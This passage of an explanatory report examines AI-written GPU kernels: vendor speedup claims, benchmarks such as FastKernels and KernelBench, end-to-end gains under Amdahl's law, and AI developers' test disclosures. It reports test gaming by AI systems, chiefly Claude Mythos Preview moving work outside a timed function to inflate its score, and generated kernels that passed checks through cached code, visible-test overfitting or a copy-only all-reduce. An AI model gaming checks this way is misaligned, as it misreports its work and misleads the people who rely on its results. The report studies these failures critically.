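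The prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Shapes from these prompts are more realistic than invented ones, but they don't come from any company's live traffic. Requests from coding agents, for example, can be far longer than a typical chat. Because duplicates were removed, a rare shape also counts as much as a common one in an average over the workloads. A company could fix both problems by recording its own traffic and weighting each shape by how often it occurs.

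A function called apply() installs the generated kernels. Before the serving program starts, apply() discards every kernel whose error is too large, then builds an index of the fastest remaining kernel for each kind of input. When the program calls an operation, apply() looks up the input's shape and runs the listed kernel. The original function stays in place as a fallback, and an engineer can send all calls back to it by turning off one setting. Nobody has to edit the serving program, which matters if the selected kernels change every week.

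Each lookup takes 1 to 2 microseconds. To measure the total overhead, Xing and colleagues used apply() to replace a normalization kernel in SGLang with an identical copy. Full requests took less than 0.8% longer. Kernels that the index rarely lists are compiled when first needed, so the first request with an unusual shape could be noticeably slow.

Xing and colleagues also used apply() to install the two generated kernels that were slower than the original with 64 requests at once. A properly filtered index would have kept the original for that case. The test is level 2 evidence that FlashInfer-Bench can swap kernels in a real serving program, but not that the swap makes serving faster.

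### Databricks' plan for a free agent and a strict checker

Databricks, a data and AI company that sells model serving, built a kernel-writing system called Proteus, whose main idea is specialization. A general library kernel has to handle many models and batch sizes, but if agents can write new kernels with little effort, each model could have its own. A September 2026 company post by Li, Khudia and Jin, *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, reports that Databricks' kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones available in the serving program vLLM.

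Proteus starts by checking that the task is properly described and timing the existing kernel. Agents then propose new kernels. Each one has to compile, pass static checks, and produce output that matches a controlled reference before Proteus times it. Proteus times the best ones again before using them as starting points for the next round.

Li and colleagues at first thought that searching for fast kernels would be the hard part, but found that measuring them properly came first. While working on kernels for rotary position embeddings, a step that encodes each token's position, they met several false speedups:

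- One kernel could reuse compiled code left over from an earlier attempt, while a fair test would have built everything from scratch.

- Another could record its GPU launches in a CUDA graph, which replays them as a single unit. The baseline still launched each step separately, so the comparison included an advantage that had nothing to do with the kernel.

- A third was fast on the input sizes in the visible tests and slow on others.

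Proteus now clears compiled code between attempts, times the generated kernel and the baseline the same way, sometimes with several different timers, and hides some of the tests. It also flags any speedup that exceeds the chip's physical limits, such as one above 100x. That rule would have caught the softmax kernel with a 283x speedup but not the one with a more plausible 1.741x speedup, so it can't replace a good correctness check.

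Li and colleagues want the next version to divide the work more clearly between the agent and a strict outer system. The agent would decide how to write the kernel, including whether to change its structure, switch programming languages or abandon a design. The outer system would do all the testing and timing, and would choose which results and lessons from earlier runs the agent sees. They argue that if the agent timed its own kernels, the old problems with leftover code and unequal comparisons would return.

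The reported kernels came from a more restrictive version, which usually gave the model the current best kernel, asked for a small edit, tested the result and repeated the process. The 1.8 to 5.2 times range is therefore not evidence that a freer agent does better. A contest at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference, offers a little evidence that it does. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, entered two Gated DeltaNet kernels, one from an agent that set its own strategy and one from an agent that had human help. The autonomous entry came first and the assisted one second, but the difference in a single contest could easily be luck.

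The outer system's memory also caused problems. During one long run, Proteus used most of its tokens to retrieve and sort notes from earlier attempts instead of writing kernels. Very general notes, such as advice to use on-chip memory better, were too vague to act on, while very specific ones often misled the model on the next operation. Li and colleagues now keep only short lessons that name both a situation and an action, along with brief notes on recent failures.

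The one worked example from Li and colleagues, a Gated DeltaNet kernel that updates the model's running state as it generates each token, has a smaller speedup than the headline range. On a B200, the fastest generated kernel was about 1.4 times as fast as the baseline, taking 0.018 milliseconds instead of 0.025. The best speedup on any shape was 1.6 times. The winning kernel was written for a batch of four requests and particular matrix sizes, so they call it safe only for that shape.

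These kernels run so briefly that the time spent choosing between them matters. The fastest kernel saves 7 microseconds per call, and a lookup like FlashInfer-Bench's would take up 1 or 2 of those. Xing and colleagues say this overhead becomes negligible when the engine uses CUDA graphs, as long as it warms up properly first. A system with hundreds of specialized kernels would need a similar way to reduce the overhead to keep its gains.

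Databricks doesn't say that any of these kernels serve customers. It also doesn't give an end-to-end gain for Qwen 3.5 122B or the kernels' share of runtime. It describes production-ready systems for generating kernels as an unsolved challenge, which suggests that Proteus wasn't yet a routine part of its service. The speedups are level 1 evidence from a vendor, with a sensible baseline and an unusually frank account of what went wrong in testing.

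### Together AI's engineer sign-off

Together AI, which sells access to open models, makes a stronger claim about production. It launched Together Compiler in November 2026, and its *Polymorphic Inference* says the compiler uses AI agents "to keep production inference tuned". This is a level 3 claim, but it doesn't identify a specific kernel running in the service.

Together AI's engineers must approve every change an agent makes before it reaches production, however well the kernel does in testing, according to *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026). The agents test hundreds of candidates in a single run, and the company says it can offer higher throughput within 24 hours of a new open model's release. It hasn't published how the review works, so customers can't tell whether an engineer reads the code line by line or mainly looks at the test results.

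Agarwal and colleagues believed for two days that the blockwise softmax worked, even though they were studying such kernels. An engineer who saw only its passing test and plausible speedup would probably have approved it. Human review helps most when the engineer can ask for new tests or check that the algorithm is correct.

The headline gain is up to 3.7 times more tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X. If this means 3.7 times as many tokens, the same traffic would need 27% of the GPUs. But the number comes from Together AI's own benchmarks, Cross gives no baseline for it, and no independent test has appeared. The baseline matters a great deal on this chip because its software has been improving quickly. SemiAnalysis found that throughput per MI355X rose by up to 19 times in three months for one large Qwen model running in SGLang. A gain of 3.7 times over software a few months old might therefore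 not show that agents do better than the engineers who maintain SGLang.

A second result has a clearer baseline, the megakernels that the company's engineers wrote by hand in 2025. A megakernel runs a model's entire forward pass as a single kernel, which avoids the gaps between launches. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that the compiler's kernels produce 2,118 tokens per second on a B200, compared with 1,649 for the hand-written megakernels, a gain of 28%. The test used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, and small models spend a larger share of their time on launches and other overhead than large models do. The gain could be quite different on a model a hundred times larger.

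After an engineer has approved a kernel, a company can still limit the damage from a mistake. In a shadow test, the new version processes copies of live requests while users continue to receive the old version's answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version first. Together AI offers customers both methods, according to *the production platform for open weight ai inference*, and automatically returns to the old version if a measurement crosses a limit the customer has set. These methods work for any deployment, but they suit kernels well because live traffic will contain input shapes that no one thought to test. For a kernel, the limits should cover the quality of the answers as well as speed and error messages, because a faulty kernel may make answers worse without running slowly or crashing.

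### Vendors' figures and the shortage of reviewers

Baseten's *Agentic kernels in production* reports gains for whole models from an agent system that looks for slow parts of a model, writes new kernels and tests them in the company's serving software. On two image-generation models, the system cut the time per request by 42.3% (Qwen-Image, making it 1.73 times as fast) and 15.2% (FLUX.2). On MiniMax M3, a language model, it raised tokens per second by a modest 5.5%, as one might expect where experts have already worked hard on the main kernels.

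NVIDIA's engineers reported a much larger gain for Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) summarizes their October 16 post on vLLM's blog. With help from agents, they replaced or fused most of the operations vLLM runs to generate tokens. This reduced each layer from 23 kernels to 13, and its running time from 130 microseconds to 69. In tests without speculative decoding (a technique that guesses several tokens ahead), generation throughput rose by a factor of 1.62 to 1.88 on 16 GPUs and 1.31 to 1.58 on 8.

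Another comparison is less fair because the baseline ran on 8 GPUs and the new version on 16. It shows the speed each user sees on agent workloads rising from 223.7 to 403.2 tokens per second, but some of that improvement may come from the extra hardware. 杨 describes the work both as agent-assisted and as hand-written, so it is unclear how much of the code agents wrote.

All of these figures come from companies that sell the service or the chips.

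| Source | What the company sells | Reported gain | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Model serving | 1.8 to 5.2 times | Individual kernels, compared with vLLM's best |
| Cross, on Together AI | Model serving | Up to 3.7 times | Tokens per GPU on an MI355X, no baseline given |
| Together AI | Model serving | 28% | Tokens per second for a small model, compared with hand-written megakernels |
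| Baseten | Model serving | 5.5% | Tokens per second for MiniMax M3 |
| 杨, on NVIDIA | GPUs | 1.31 to 1.88 times | Kimi K3's throughput while generating, compared with standard vLLM |

A vendor can choose which models, chips and batch sizes to report, and it has an incentive to choose those where its system did best, so five published successes don't show what a typical model would gain. The figures may still be accurate. The vLLM comparisons are easier to check than most because vLLM is open source and anyone with the hardware can run the baseline.

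NVIDIA's engineers also say that agents now produce kernel code much faster than people can review and maintain it. Li and colleagues make a similar point about testing, which has to run on real GPUs, in isolation and more than once. Specialization makes this worse. A separate kernel for every combination of ten models, three kinds of chip, twenty important operations and five ranges of batch size would mean 3,000 kernels. At two hours each, reviewing them would take an engineer 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Some of that work would have to be repeated after the next update to a model or compiler. Companies that want kernels this specialized will have to either trust automated tests for most of them or use such kernels only for operations where the gain justifies an engineer's time.

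## How much a faster kernel speeds up the whole system

A kernel can be correct, in production and twice as fast as the one it replaced, and still save a company only 1% of its computing time. Predicting the saving requires knowing the kernel's share of total runtime, which companies rarely publish. Several research groups have measured such shares, or timed complete models with generated kernels installed, and found end-to-end gains much smaller than the kernel speedups. Amdahl's law explains part of the difference. The rest arises because many generated kernels stop working, or stop being faster, outside the test they passed.

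### An 84% speedup that became 3%

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, let a group of agents work unattended for three weeks on 235 kernel problems that NVIDIA had drawn from open models. Lin, Modi and colleagues report in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* that the agents beat the baseline, PyTorch code that a single agent had already optimized, on 149 of the problems. The geometric mean speedup over all 235 was 38%.

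One AI-generated kernel, which computes attention while Llama 3.1 8B processes its prompt, ran 84% faster than the human-written kernel in the FlashInfer library, a stronger baseline than the other kernels were compared with. When the kernel was installed in SGLang, a real serving program, the time to the first token of an answer improved by 3%.

Lin and colleagues estimate that this attention step takes 2% to 5% of the time spent reading the prompt, depending on how the server is set up. With a kernel speedup of 1.84, Amdahl's law gives

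time saved = f · (1 − 1/1.84) = 0.46 · f

which is 0.9% for a share of 2% and 2.3% for a share of 5%. A saving of 3% would take a share of 6.6%, so the reported gain is slightly too large for the reported share. Rounding could explain much of this, since a saving of 2.5% needs a share of only 5.5%. The 84% is also an average, and the requests in the test may have used shapes with larger speedups. It's hard to say more without the number of requests and the spread between runs, which the post doesn't give.

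Speeding up a kernel that takes 5% of the total running time can save at most 5%. This kernel also runs only on the prompt, so a faster version doesn't speed up the tokens after the first.

### Runtime shares in seven workloads

Agarwal and colleagues, who exposed the kernel with the false 283-fold speedup, also asked how much of a model's runtime generated kernels can affect. They profiled seven workloads on A100 GPUs and classified the kernels by name. They counted cuBLAS matrix multiplications, cuDNN convolutions and FlashAttention as "already optimal". They classed normalizations, softmax, reductions, embedding lookups and element-by-element steps as "addressable", meaning that a generated kernel could improve them.

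| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Highest possible overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (DeepSeek-R1 version), inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| DLRM, a recommendation model, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 1.72 |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | 1.86 |
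| ResNet-50, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | 2.24 |
| DLRM, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 2.39 |

The last column applies Amdahl's law to the measured shares and assumes that the addressable kernels take no time. If every kernel except matrix multiplication and attention took no time, the 70B model would run only 10% faster. The addressable share is smaller in the 70B model than in the 14B model because larger models do larger matrix multiplications. Faster kernels could not speed up training much more than inference. In the 14B model, updating the parameters takes another 18.2% of the time, but that step already runs about as fast as the GPU's memory can supply the data.

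To estimate a realistic gain, Agarwal and colleagues in effect calculate

expected saving = addressable share · win rate · (1 − 1/s)

where the win rate is how often a generated kernel beats the baseline and s is the median speedup when it does. For GPT-5.6 on KernelBench's single operations they use a win rate of 37% and a speedup of 1.235. That gives savings of 0.6% to 1.2% for the transformers, in line with the "roughly 1%" in their abstract. Their main table has 1.32% to 2.49% instead, although it describes the win rate and speedup as specific to each domain. Those numbers come out only if one uses the results for recommendation kernels, a 41.7% win rate and a 1.552-times speedup, so the lower range is the better estimate for transformers.

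The recommendation results come from 12 problems that Agarwal and colleagues wrote themselves. Generated kernels were faster than PyTorch on five of them. The largest speedup, 6.9 times, came from a kernel that does eight table lookups at once and writes the joined result directly, whereas PyTorch runs eight lookups and then joins the results.

For DLRM inference, the formula gives a saving of 8.63%. But a single embedding kernel takes 37.4% of DLRM's inference time, so the actual saving depends mostly on whether a generated kernel can be faster than that one. A generated replacement with the median speedup would save about 13% by itself. If no generated kernel is faster, the remaining addressable kernels would save around 3%. Either way, there is more to gain than in a transformer, which helps explain why Meta's largest throughput gains came from advertising models.

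The profiles cover one type of GPU and one batch size and shape per workload, and a different batch size would change the shares.

### Faster matrix multiplication and attention

The 1% estimate applies only to systems that don't change the matrix multiplication and attention kernels. Agarwal and colleagues assume those kernels are already optimal, and they didn't test whether a model could beat them in the workloads they profiled.

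The "already optimal" kernels take 79.8% of the 14B model's inference time, so a system that can improve them has far more runtime to work on than one limited to the addressable kernels. Making them all 3% faster would save 0.798 · (1 − 1/1.03) = 2.3% of the runtime, about twice the expected saving from all the addressable kernels. The runtime is also concentrated in a few kernels. In the 70B model, four cuBLAS kernels account for 82.8% of it, so making those four 5% faster would save nearly 4%.

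Google's tiling rule is an example, since it sped up a matrix multiplication by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. NVIDIA's AVO agent has beaten the best attention kernels, though only by about 3% on average. Fusion also escapes the limit, because a kernel that combines a matrix multiplication with the steps around it removes some of the other steps' memory traffic and launches. This may be how NVIDIA's engineers and agents made Kimi K3 at least 1.3 times as fast, more than the 1.20 that the table allows for Qwen's inference. (The model and the chips were different, so this is only a rough comparison.)

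In practice, agents often fail to match these kernels. Lin and colleagues report that Cursor's agents wrote a matrix multiplication kernel from scratch that reached 86% of cuBLAS's speed. On the small matrices that are common when a model generates tokens, it was up to 9% faster than cuBLAS. If matrix multiplication took 70% of the running time and every multiplication ran 9% faster, the saving would be 5.8%, about twice the saving from the 84% faster attention kernel. But 9% was the best case, and the kernel was slower than cuBLAS overall.

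### Kernels from Alibaba's live traffic

In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how processing time is divided on Alibaba's chips, which seven laboratory profiles can't show. They traced live inference on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators, a mix of NVIDIA H20s and a non-NVIDIA chip anonymized as XPU-A. They built a benchmark of 30 operators and 440 frequently used shapes from 1,303 profiles of about 20 deployed models.

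Each operator has a weight based on its share of GPU time. The five heaviest account for about 64% of the total, including 36% for one attention operator. An ordinary benchmark would give that operator the same weight as a rarely used normalization.

The score compares a kernel with the hardware's limit instead of with existing software. For each shape, the shortest possible time is

T = max(F/P, M/β)

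where F is the number of arithmetic operations, P the chip's peak arithmetic speed, M the number of bytes moved and β the memory bandwidth. A kernel that takes four times as long as T scores 25%. The overall score is the weighted average across operators, and an operator with no correct kernel scores zero.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on XPU-A. The last column gives the median ratio of the generated kernel's speed to the deployed kernel's, counting only operators for which the model wrote a correct kernel.

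| Model | Correct results | Share of hardware limit reached | Speed relative to deployed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 10.7% | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 5.9% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 4.7% | 0.19 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 4.3% | 0.33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 1.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 1.2% | 0.12 |

Claude Opus 4.7 almost matched the deployed kernel on a typical operator, but GPT-5.5's overall score is nearly twice as high because it did better on the attention operator that makes up 36% of the score. GPT-5.5 reached 7% of the hardware limit on that operator, and Opus reached 1%. Both models did much better on memory-bound operators, which carry less weight.

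The 10.7% is measured against the hardware limit, which deployed kernels also fall short of, so it doesn't mean that the best generated kernels run at a tenth of production speed. On one awkward attention shape, Alibaba's existing kernel reached only about 36% of the limit. The test was also unusually hard, because the models had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language that their training data barely covers. Yang and colleagues chose it to see whether models could learn from the documentation. A company that wanted the fastest kernel would normally let the model use a language well covered in its training data.

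Many correct answers contained little FlyDSL. Qwen3.7-Max got 84.8% of the results right, but only 43.8% of its answers' running time was spent in FlyDSL code. The rest was spent mostly in PyTorch functions or finished vendor kernels.

Yang and colleagues then built an agent, AKA, that profiles each kernel, looks up advice in a library of 244 documents and 298 reference kernels, and makes one kind of change at a time. When it runs out of changes to try, a fresh agent takes over with only part of the search history, so that earlier failures don't keep it from trying a promising approach. They tried AKA with two models on three operators.

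| Operator | Weight | Qwen3.7-Max alone | With AKA | Opus 4.7 alone | With AKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-attention state update | 1.4% | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.04 | 1.31 |
| Attention over a long sequence | 2.0% | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Attention while generating tokens | 2.1% | 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 1.27 |

All six AKA kernels were faster than the ones Alibaba uses, which are again the baseline. Some of the speedup is due to the library, which already had a FlyDSL kernel for the state update that the agent could adapt. Yang and colleagues tested only one shape per operator and timed each kernel once.

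The three operators together have 5.5% of the weight. If the speedups with Opus 4.7 held for every shape, Amdahl's law would give a saving of about 1.1% of the GPU time that the benchmark covers. Across 10,000 accelerators, that would free roughly 100, which could easily be worth the agent's computing costs. But AKA's results don't cover the heaviest attention operator, which has more than six times the combined weight of these three.

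### Installing whole sets of kernels in real models

In the studies so far, only Cursor's researchers put a generated kernel into a running model, and they did it for one kernel. *FastKernels*, which first appeared in May 2026, makes such tests routine. Its 384 tasks come from 47 model architectures and range from single operations to complete models. The larger tasks call the smaller ones, so researchers can put a new kernel straight into the model its task came from. The baselines are the kernels in vLLM and other production frameworks.

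For the October revision, the researchers gave five agents 133 tasks from 11 models, on B200 GPUs. One agent, Dr. Kernel, uses a small model trained to write kernels. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. KDA and AKO add procedures for kernel work to Claude Opus 5, and KDA also uses GPT-5.6 Sol to review the code. The agents worked for a total of 6,914 hours.

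A kernel won if it passed every test and was at least as fast as the production version. Each agent first worked on every task separately, then rewrote the larger kernels using its own winning smaller ones. The researchers installed all the winning kernels for a model at once and ran the model. If it crashed or its output was wrong, they removed kernels until it worked or they reached a fixed number of attempts.

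Only 20% of the winning sets ran correctly without changes. The agents' kernel speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times produced end-to-end speedups of at most 1.25 times. The 1.25 figure must be an average over models, because AKO made the object detector YOLOv10n 1.32 times as fast.

| Agent | Winning kernels installed | Kept in a working model | Attempts with no working set, out of 22 | End-to-end score |
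|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 364 | 338 | 0 | 1.07 |
| AKO | 391 | 239 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Dr. Kernel | 107 | 56 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Claude Code | 365 | 178 | 8 | 0.35 |
| Codex | 333 | 129 | 8 | 0.30 |

In isolated tests, Claude Code did at least as well as KDA at every level, but KDA's end-to-end score is three times Claude Code's. The score combines speed with correctness and the share of models covered, and KDA leads mainly because its kernels kept working. Where both agents produced a working set of kernels, the speeds were often similar. On the image generator FLUX.1, for example, KDA's first set raised throughput by 22% and Claude Code's by 16%, while on the language model GLA, Claude Code's gain was larger, at 27% compared with 11% for KDA.

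Dr. Kernel's third place also shows how much caution helps a system's score. Dr. Kernel replaced few kernels and left most models running at about their old speed. A company would prefer that to a crash but would have little reason to pay for it.

Language models gained the least. On the four large ones for which vLLM is the production standard, working kernel sets changed throughput by at most 6%, with one apparent exception. Codex's set for Qwen3-Next raised throughput by 15%, but its outputs differed from the reference far more than those of the other sets.

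Even without AI-written kernels, vLLM gets faster over time. Between two 2026 releases 127 days apart, the median model's throughput rose by 7% on B200 GPUs and 3% on the older H200. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b became 2.8 times as fast on the B200 as support for its number format improved. An agent's lead of a few percent over one release may therefore disappear with the next.

### Why kernels lose their lead inside a system

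The researchers recorded a cause for 245 of the kernels they had to remove. Of these, 127 crashed on the shapes the serving engine sent them, 84 broke model compilation, and 27 ran but gave wrong outputs. The remaining seven hung or failed to load.

Kernels that pass the kernel test can still crash on real shapes because the test normally uses only five combinations of settings and shapes per operator, including the smallest, the median and the largest. The 11 models made 12.4 million calls to the tested operations, with about 87,700 distinct combinations. Half of the operators had no more than seven combinations, but others had thousands because the number of tokens changes from step to step, so an agent can pass with a kernel that fails on most of them.

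Input values also affect speed. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a gate sends each token to a few expert subnetworks. The researchers found that random numbers spread the work almost evenly over the experts, while real requests concentrated it on some of them. Random tokens also concentrated the work, but mostly on different experts than real requests did. Only 4 of the 16 busiest experts were the same. Someone who tunes a kernel on random inputs may be optimizing for a load that never occurs.

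Most of the compilation failures come from interface mismatches. A production module has to accept weights in a prepared layout, read and write the engine's cache, and let PyTorch's compiler trace it for any number of tokens. A kernel can multiply matrices correctly and still fail to meet one of these requirements. In the May version of the test, another agent, KernelAgent, got 26 of 40 single operations right but only 2 of 36 larger modules.

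Combining kernels that work separately can also break them. When the researchers ran the agents' larger kernels on top of their smaller ones, 55 previously correct kernels gave wrong results, including 26 written by Codex. The kernels that still worked changed fairly little in speed.

Launch overhead can cancel a speedup without causing an error. The CPU has to issue each kernel to the GPU, which typically takes a few microseconds. Suppose issuing a kernel takes 6 microseconds and running it takes 4. The GPU then has to wait for the next kernel, so a new version that runs in 2 microseconds saves no time. Serving programs use CUDA graphs to reduce this overhead. Fusing two kernels also helps because it removes a launch, but a test that times only the GPU's work will miss that part of the gain.

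When a model is too large for one chip, it is split across several, which have to exchange results. Suppose each layer needs 8 milliseconds of computing and 10 of communication. If the two happen at the same time, the layer takes 10 milliseconds, and faster computing doesn't help. If they happen one after the other, the layer takes 18 milliseconds, and cutting the computing time by a quarter saves 2 milliseconds, or 11%.

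Communication kernels are hard to test on a single chip. One of the May tasks was all-reduce, in which every chip ends up with the sum of all the chips' results. KernelAgent checked its version in a single process, where the sum is the same as the input, so a kernel that only copied its input passed the check but gave the wrong answer every time on four GPUs.

### Whether newer models have changed the results

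Newer models have become much better at beating production kernels in isolated tests. In May, none of the three agents in *FastKernels* matched the production kernels on average. The best agent, Codex, got all 88 kernels correct, but they ran at 0.94 times the baseline's speed. Its single-operation kernels ran at 1.16 times the baseline's speed when the baseline was plain PyTorch, but at 0.93 times when it was a vendor's or expert's kernel. By October, the agents' average speedups were 1.6 times or more. The tasks, agents and GPUs had all changed, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from better models, but given its size, much of it probably did.

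The October results still show a gap between kernel speedups and end-to-end gains, and better models will close only part of it. They can reduce crashes and interface errors. KDA, an agent with a review step, already avoids many of these, perhaps because of that step. It kept 93% of its winning kernels, compared with 49% for Claude Code with the same main model. But a better kernel doesn't raise the runtime share of the operation it replaces. If agents leave a language model's large matrix multiplications and attention unchanged, speeding up the rest of the runtime can yield a gain of at most 10% to 20% in Agarwal and colleagues' profiles.

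A model that could reliably beat cuBLAS and FlashAttention would change this. If those kernels take 80% of the time, making them 10% faster would save 7.3% of the total. In the Alibaba tests, GPT-5.5 reached 7% of the hardware limit on the main attention operator, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since replaced the models tested, so that figure is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The October tests are a better guide. In them, the newer models barely sped up the large language models, which vendors and experts had already optimized the most.

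## Kernel test scores and production disclosures from AI developers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had made a test kernel 399 times as fast. Google's tiling rule, the best-documented change to a production kernel, made that kernel 23% faster. The results are compatible because Anthropic's test probably starts from slow code, while Google started from a rule its experts had written. Companies can publish test scores without revealing anything about the kernels they use in production, so outsiders often have only the scores to judge by.

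### METR's kernel study of 2025

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much a kernel score depends on how people run the test. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, had earlier built RE-Bench, which uses varied tasks to measure whether agents can do a day's worth of machine-learning engineering. For the kernel study, METR took the first three levels of KernelBench, dropped 45 flawed tasks and added 14 harder ones based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. One filter removed tasks whose correct outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. That filter would have excluded the softmax task that a kernel passed after writing only 0.3% of its output.

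METR's agent ran eight attempts at a time on each task. Whenever an attempt finished, the agent picked one of the results so far, taking their speed into account, and started a new attempt from it. Most models got 300 attempts per task. The task's score was the speedup of the best attempt, or 1 if every attempt was slower than the original PyTorch code, since a user could keep that code. The overall score was the geometric mean of the task scores.

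On this measure, the kernels that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 wrote for the original KernelBench tests scored 1.05 when METR took the best one for each task. With METR's agent, the same three models scored 1.81. The improvement came mainly from the agent, better prompts and a budget of up to $35 instead of about $1. A low score may therefore only mean that the testers put in too little effort. o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model, reached 1.81 by itself, and the best attempts from all the models together reached 2.01, which halves the running time.

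METR calculated that optimizing a program with o3-mini saves money if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on an H100. A 1.81x speedup cuts 27 hours to about 15, so the optimization costs about as much as 12 hours of H100 time. Human experts often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, which few small projects can justify.

The baseline was ordinary PyTorch code, though, and METR warned against concluding that agents could automate kernel engineering. It estimated that leading AI developers spend about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model architecture, roughly 100,000 times the resources its agent used. The agent never wrote a kernel as sophisticated as FlashAttention-2 and failed to adapt it to new constraints. METR doubted that a similar agent could ever write kernels that sophisticated. Thirteen months later, NVIDIA's more elaborate AVO agent produced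 kernels that outperformed FlashAttention-4 by about 3% on average.

KernelBench has also changed since then. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, enlarged the inputs so that the kernels run longer. The running time for ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers to zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds, which can make up much of a 0.013-millisecond measurement, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

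### Anthropic's kernel task

Anthropic reports results from its own kernel test in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models' abilities and risks. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the test only as a "performance engineering kernel optimization challenge" with several variants. Two of them are called "multicore" and "vec", which suggests that the starting code runs on one processor core and handles one number at a time. If so, standard techniques alone would produce large speedups.

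| Model | Kernel task, best run | Training-code task, average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.73 times | 1.88 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.65 times | 2.99 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252.42 times | 16.53 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 times | 34 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399.42 times | 51.91 times |

The figures for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 come from the 2025 card, and the others from the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview. The 2026 card gives kernel scores only for the hard variant. The 2025 card doesn't specify which variant Opus 4 sped up 72.65 times, so that score may not be comparable with the newer ones.

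Anthropic also estimates that a person would need one hour to make the kernel in this task 4 times as fast as the starting code, eight hours to make it 200 times as fast and 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Speed therefore increases by a factor of 50 between the first hour and the eighth, but only by a factor of 1.5 over the next 32 hours. Heavily used production kernels tend to have most of the possible speedup already, because experts have spent weeks or months on them. Mythos Preview's kernel is 1.33 times as fast as the estimated 40-hour result. That is still impressive, and it is much closer to the gains that companies report from production than the kernel's speedup over the starting code is.

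The scores are also noisy, because each is the best of an unstated number of runs. Opus 4.6 scored lower than the earlier Opus 4.5. With an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and feedback), Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 427 times, higher than Mythos Preview's with the standard scaffold. Improving the scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score as much as switching to the stronger Mythos Preview did.

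Anthropic designed these tests to rule out the danger that a model could greatly accelerate AI research. A model that fails them probably lacks a skill it would need to do that, but a pass is much less informative because research takes many other skills. Recent models pass nearly all the tests, and Anthropic didn't use the results when it decided whether Mythos Preview had crossed the company's threshold for automated research. It relied mainly on its experience of the model in daily work and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. In July 2026, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.

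### From 3 to 52 times on training code

Anthropic's other well-known speed test measures how much Claude can speed up training code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an essay on how AI speeds up its own development, Anthropic says it runs this test with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026.

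The figures match those for the "LLM training" task in the system cards. In the 2025 card, Anthropic describes the starting code as a "CPU-only small language model training implementation". The test therefore doesn't involve GPUs, TPUs or the kernels that take up most of the time in a large training run.

A speedup of 52 times is possible only if the starting code wastes nearly all of its running time. If the fastest version does the same arithmetic at the same precision, the original code used less than 2% of the CPU's capacity. A company training a large model can't afford to start with code that inefficient. If its accelerators already run at 40% of their peak arithmetic speed, an invented but reasonable figure, a rewrite that does the same arithmetic at the same precision could make training at most 2.5 times as fast. A large run also has to move data among thousands of chips, which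 often limits its speed and which a CPU test doesn't measure.

Anthropic gives a similar warning in a footnote, writing that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and "should not be read as a real-world training speedup." It suggests comparing results on the same task instead. Mythos Preview's code ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's on the same task, which is a large improvement, though better scaffolds and prompts may explain part of it, as they did in METR's study.

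A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, according to Anthropic. Mythos Preview's version is 13 times as fast as that person's. The essay calls this superhuman, which seems fair when the comparison is with a few hours of human work. But Anthropic gives only this one comparison for the training task, so we can't tell how much faster the same person could make the code in a week, or a team in a month.

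Mythos Preview also found a way to cheat on the test. It moved all the work from the timed function into another function that ran outside the timed part, so the timed function only had to look up the result. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, and people checked all the top-scoring runs by hand. Companies that publish such scores without such a review could easily be reporting results inflated by similar tricks.

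### What four companies disclose

Anthropic, Google, Meta and Cursor have all published evidence about AI and kernels, but they have disclosed very different things.

| Company | Result in a test | Change in production | Reported gain | Baseline in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 399 times on a kernel, 52 times on small-model training code | No kernel named in its 2026 essay | None given | None given |
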